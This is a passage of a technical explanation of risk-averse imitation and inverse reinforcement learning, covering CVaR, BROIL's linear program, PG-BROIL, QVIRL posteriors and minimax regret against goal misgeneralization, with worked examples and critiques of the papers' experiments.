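The value at risk at level α is the highest return that a policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least α. For α = 0.6, the shortcut's value at risk is 5, because three of its five returns are 5 or more. It would still be 5 if the return of −20 were −2,000.

The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst 1 − α fraction of the distribution, so it depends on how bad the worst outcomes are. For α = 0.6, the shortcut's CVaR is −10, the average of −20 and 0. With α = 0, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and with α = 0.8 or more, it is the worst of the five returns.

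A common definition of CVaR averages all returns no higher than the value at risk. Here that would count the return of 5 as part of the tail and give −5, so the definition is reliable only for continuous distributions. BROIL uses a formula that also works for samples:

CVaR = max over σ of [σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α)],

where X is the return. At σ = 0, only the return of −20 falls below σ, so the average shortfall is 20/5 = 4 and the formula gives 0 − 4/0.4 = −10.

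CVaR is itself a worst case. As *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, it equals the lowest expected value that an adversary with limited power can produce by changing the probabilities of the outcomes. The adversary can multiply each probability by at most 1/(1 − α). For α = 0.6 the limit is 2.5, so the adversary can raise the probabilities of −20 and 0 from 0.2 to 0.5 each, which again gives −10.

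### BROIL's linear program

Let w₁, …, w_N be the sampled weight vectors, pᵢ their probabilities and ψᵢ the learner's score under wᵢ. BROIL's linear program is

maximise λ Σ pᵢψᵢ + (1 − λ)[σ − Σ pᵢzᵢ / (1 − α)]

subject to zᵢ ≥ σ − ψᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for each sampled reward, and the flow constraints on u.

At the optimum, zᵢ is the amount by which ψᵢ falls below σ, or zero if it doesn't. The parameter λ balances the expected score (λ = 1) against CVaR (λ = 0). The program in the paper's appendix has a plus sign on the zᵢ term where it needs a minus. With the plus sign, the program would have no finite maximum for λ below 1.

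The user also chooses whether the score measures the return, (Φᵀu)·wᵢ, or the learner's margin over the expert, (Φᵀu − μ̂_E)·wᵢ, which is regret with its sign reversed. In the table, with λ = 0, the shortcut is best under the return objective, because its CVaR of −10 beats the expert's −12. Under the regret objective, copying the expert is best, because its margin is 0 and the shortcut's margin has a CVaR of −1.5. Raising λ gives more weight to the shortcut's average margin of 3, and the shortcut becomes better under the regret objective when 3λ exceeds 1.5(1 − λ), which happens when λ > ⅓.

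Scores are linear in the weights, so changing the probabilities of the rewards has the same effect as changing their average weight vector. With the regret objective, BROIL therefore solves LPAL's problem with the L1-ball replaced by the set of all average weight vectors that the limited adversary can produce. Raising λ shrinks this set towards the posterior mean.

### Why value at risk is harder to optimise

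Suppose that, under five equally likely rewards, one policy returns 10, 10, 10, 0, 0 and another returns 0, 0, 10, 10, 10. At α = 0.6, both have a value at risk of 10. An equal mixture of the two returns 5, 5, 10, 5, 5, so its value at risk is 5, lower than either policy's. A mixture's CVaR is never lower than the average of its components' CVaRs, and in this example it is 5, while each policy's is 0. This property, called concavity, lets a linear program find the best CVaR.

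To maximise value at risk, the learner has to choose which sampled rewards to ignore. With 2,000 samples and α = 0.95, it may ignore 100, and there are about 10¹⁷¹ ways to choose them. Brown and colleagues cite a proof by Delage and Mannor that the problem is NP-hard. Maximising CVaR does not require this choice, because every bad outcome in the tail counts in proportion to its size.

### Machines and an ambiguous demonstration

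Brown and colleagues' first test of BROIL used no demonstrations. A factory must decide whether to replace a machine's parts or do nothing at each of four stages of wear. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, especially for older machines. They sampled 2,000 rewards from the prior and set α to 0.99. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced parts. With λ = 0, it sometimes replaced them at the second and third stages and always at the fourth. Intermediate values greatly improved CVaR for a small loss in expected return. However, the tail contains only 20 samples, and a policy tuned to them will tend to look safer on them than on new ones.

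The second experiment used the grid of red and white cells described earlier. The single demonstration did not show what to do in the top right corner, where the shortest route to the exit crosses red cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards from the posterior. With the regret objective, the policy avoided red cells altogether at λ = 0 and took the shortcut at higher values of λ.

For comparison, they ran a maximum-entropy method and a version of LPAL that allows weights of either sign. LPAL also avoided red cells, but it was designed to match the demonstration's count of white cells, so it often acted at random and did not always reach the exit quickly. The maximum-entropy policy also wandered, sometimes through red cells. BROIL's regret version had better expected return and CVaR than either method.

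The constraints that Brown and colleagues print for this LPAL force the mismatch to be equal on every feature instead of limiting it. This should be harmless here if the learner can match the demonstration exactly. The demonstration contains no red cells, so the smallest possible common mismatch is zero, as in the correct program.

A more serious concern is that Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the same posterior that BROIL had optimised against. They did this to avoid choosing one reward as the true one, but it meant BROIL was almost certain to win. The comparison shows how the policies differ, but it is weak evidence about which would do best for a real demonstrator.

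Brown and colleagues criticize LPAL for assuming that the signs of the reward weights are known, that an adversary chooses the reward regardless of how likely it is, and that the estimate of the expert's feature expectations is very accurate. Allowing weights of either sign removes the first assumption, and BROIL's posterior removes the second. BROIL's regret objective still needs the third because it uses the same estimate. BROIL's weights have ‖w‖₂ = 1, so with 64 features an error of η in every entry of the estimate can change the regret by up to 8η, compared with η over the L1-ball. Only BROIL's return objective does not use the estimate.

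The linear program is quick to solve. It took two minutes on a laptop for a 60 by 60 grid, but this excludes sampling the posterior, which usually takes longer.

### Policy gradients for CVaR

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, by Javed and colleagues, replaces BROIL's table u with a neural network, much as Ho and colleagues did for LPAL. In each round, the algorithm, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy and uses the same simulated trajectories to compute its return under every sampled reward. It then adjusts the policy to raise a weighted sum of these returns, giving extra weight to the rewards under which the policy does worst. If the policy is the shortcut in the table and λ = ½, rewards 1 and 2 get a weight of 0.35 each and the other three get 0.1 each.

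In one test, a simulated robot could reach its goal faster by crossing a grey region that might be good or bad. The region was worth 5 per step on average, but the worst tenth of the possibilities averaged −270. The robot drove straight through the region at high λ and almost entirely avoided it at low λ. The policy for λ = 0 was worse than the one for λ = 0.2 on both expected return and CVaR. Javed and colleagues attribute such instability to the sharp cut-off between rewards inside and outside the tail. Users who want maximum caution may therefore do better with a λ slightly above zero.

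They also taught a simulated robot to collect trash without entering a grey border. They supplied three pairs of human demonstrations and marked the better one in each pair. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces per episode, compared with 3.4 for the best rival method, which copied the demonstrators' actions. A method that planned for the posterior mean collected only 1.6. It had learned a reward for staying in the white area about as large as the one for picking up trash, because the two went together in the demonstrations. PG-BROIL also took into account the many plausible rewards under which staying in the white area was bad, and this hedging improved its performance on the task as well as reducing risk.

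In the video game *Boxing*, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and the best competing method scored 1.7. For both tasks, though, Javed and colleagues reported the result for the best λ, and someone who does not know the true reward cannot choose λ this way.

### Better posteriors and more questions

Sampling becomes impractical when each proposed reward requires solving a large planning problem. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by estimating a distribution over Q values first. Getting from a reward to its Q values requires planning, but the reverse is a subtraction:

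r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

Their method, QVIRL, trains a neural network to produce an approximately Gaussian distribution over Q values, then uses it to derive the distribution over rewards. QVIRL can learn from raw screen images and averaged 19.7 points in the game *Pong*, close to the 20.0 of a strong method that estimates a single set of Q values.

On 100 random 8 by 8 grids with five short demonstrations each, Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with ValueWalk, a slower and more accurate sampling method, and AVRIL, an earlier fast approximation. They planned once for the mean reward and once for the CVaR of the worst 10%. The table gives returns under the true reward, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100.

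| Posterior | True reward inside the 90% interval | Planning for the mean | Planning for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75 | 76 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 71 | 67 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22 | 37 |

AVRIL is overconfident, since its 90% intervals contain the true reward only about half the time. A learner that planned for AVRIL's mean reward did worse than acting at random. Planning for CVaR instead recovered much of the loss but still reached only half of ValueWalk's return.

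Planning for CVaR gained little with the better posteriors. Under ValueWalk's posterior, it cut QVIRL's expected return from 106 to 90 and raised its average over the worst 10% of rewards only from 49.0 to 49.7. (Returns can exceed 100 under sampled rewards.) Bajgar and colleagues infer that QVIRL describes the tails of the posterior less accurately than its mean. Inaccurate tails are a problem for any method based on CVaR, because it relies most on the tail.

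A learner that can ask for more demonstrations can reduce its uncertainty about the reward instead of acting cautiously. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for a policy whose return is within ε of the best with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. This condition on value at risk is hard to optimise directly, but the learner can check it for a given policy by sampling rewards from the posterior and counting how often the policy is within ε of the best. Questions about the reward are useful only if the answers could change what the learner does, so once it knows which of two actions is better in some state, it does not need to know by how much.

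*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR while the learner is still collecting rewards and updating its posterior. It measures regret against the action with the best CVaR under the current posterior, whereas the usual Bayesian measure uses the best action under the true reward. Low regret therefore means that the learner chose actions with close to the best CVaR under its posterior at the time, which does not guarantee a high return.

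Minimax regret can also protect against uncertainty about a goal when the designer knows the reward. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the adversary chooses training levels instead of rewards. An agent trained in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the corner may learn to go to the corner. The adversary picks levels on which the agent's regret is high, so it favours those where the cheese is elsewhere. In one maze environment, agents trained this way still pursued the cheese even when only 1% of the original levels distinguished the two goals. The method requires measuring regret under the true reward, so it cannot help a learner that has only demonstrations.

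### When the posterior or the reward set is wrong

CVaR gives some protection against a wrong posterior. With α = 0.95, the limited adversary may multiply any reward's probability by up to 20, so the learner's true expected score is at least its computed CVaR if the posterior does not understate any reward's probability by more than a factor of 20. Raising α increases this factor, and raising λ weakens the protection.

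No factor protects against a reward that has zero posterior probability or never appears among the samples. If a group of rewards has a total probability of 0.1%, 2,000 independent draws have a 14% chance of missing all of them. The chance is higher with the correlated samples that BROIL uses. A wrong β or a missing feature can exclude the true reward, and the computed CVaR does not show this error.

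A learner can do worse than the expert even when its posterior is correct. In the example of the two routes, a learner using the regret objective with λ = ½ takes the shortcut, which scores 0.75. If reward 3 is the true one, it does worse than the expert by 5. A learner that guarded equally against all five rewards would have copied the expert and done no worse.

The worst-case planning guarantee weakens only gradually if the true weights lie outside the L1-ball. If W is too large, the guarantee still holds, but the learner forgoes improvements that the demonstrations would have justified. An analyst with a credible model of the expert's mistakes can usually do better with BROIL. If the analyst would have to invent the prior and β, there is more reason to accept the lost improvements, especially when the expert is already good.
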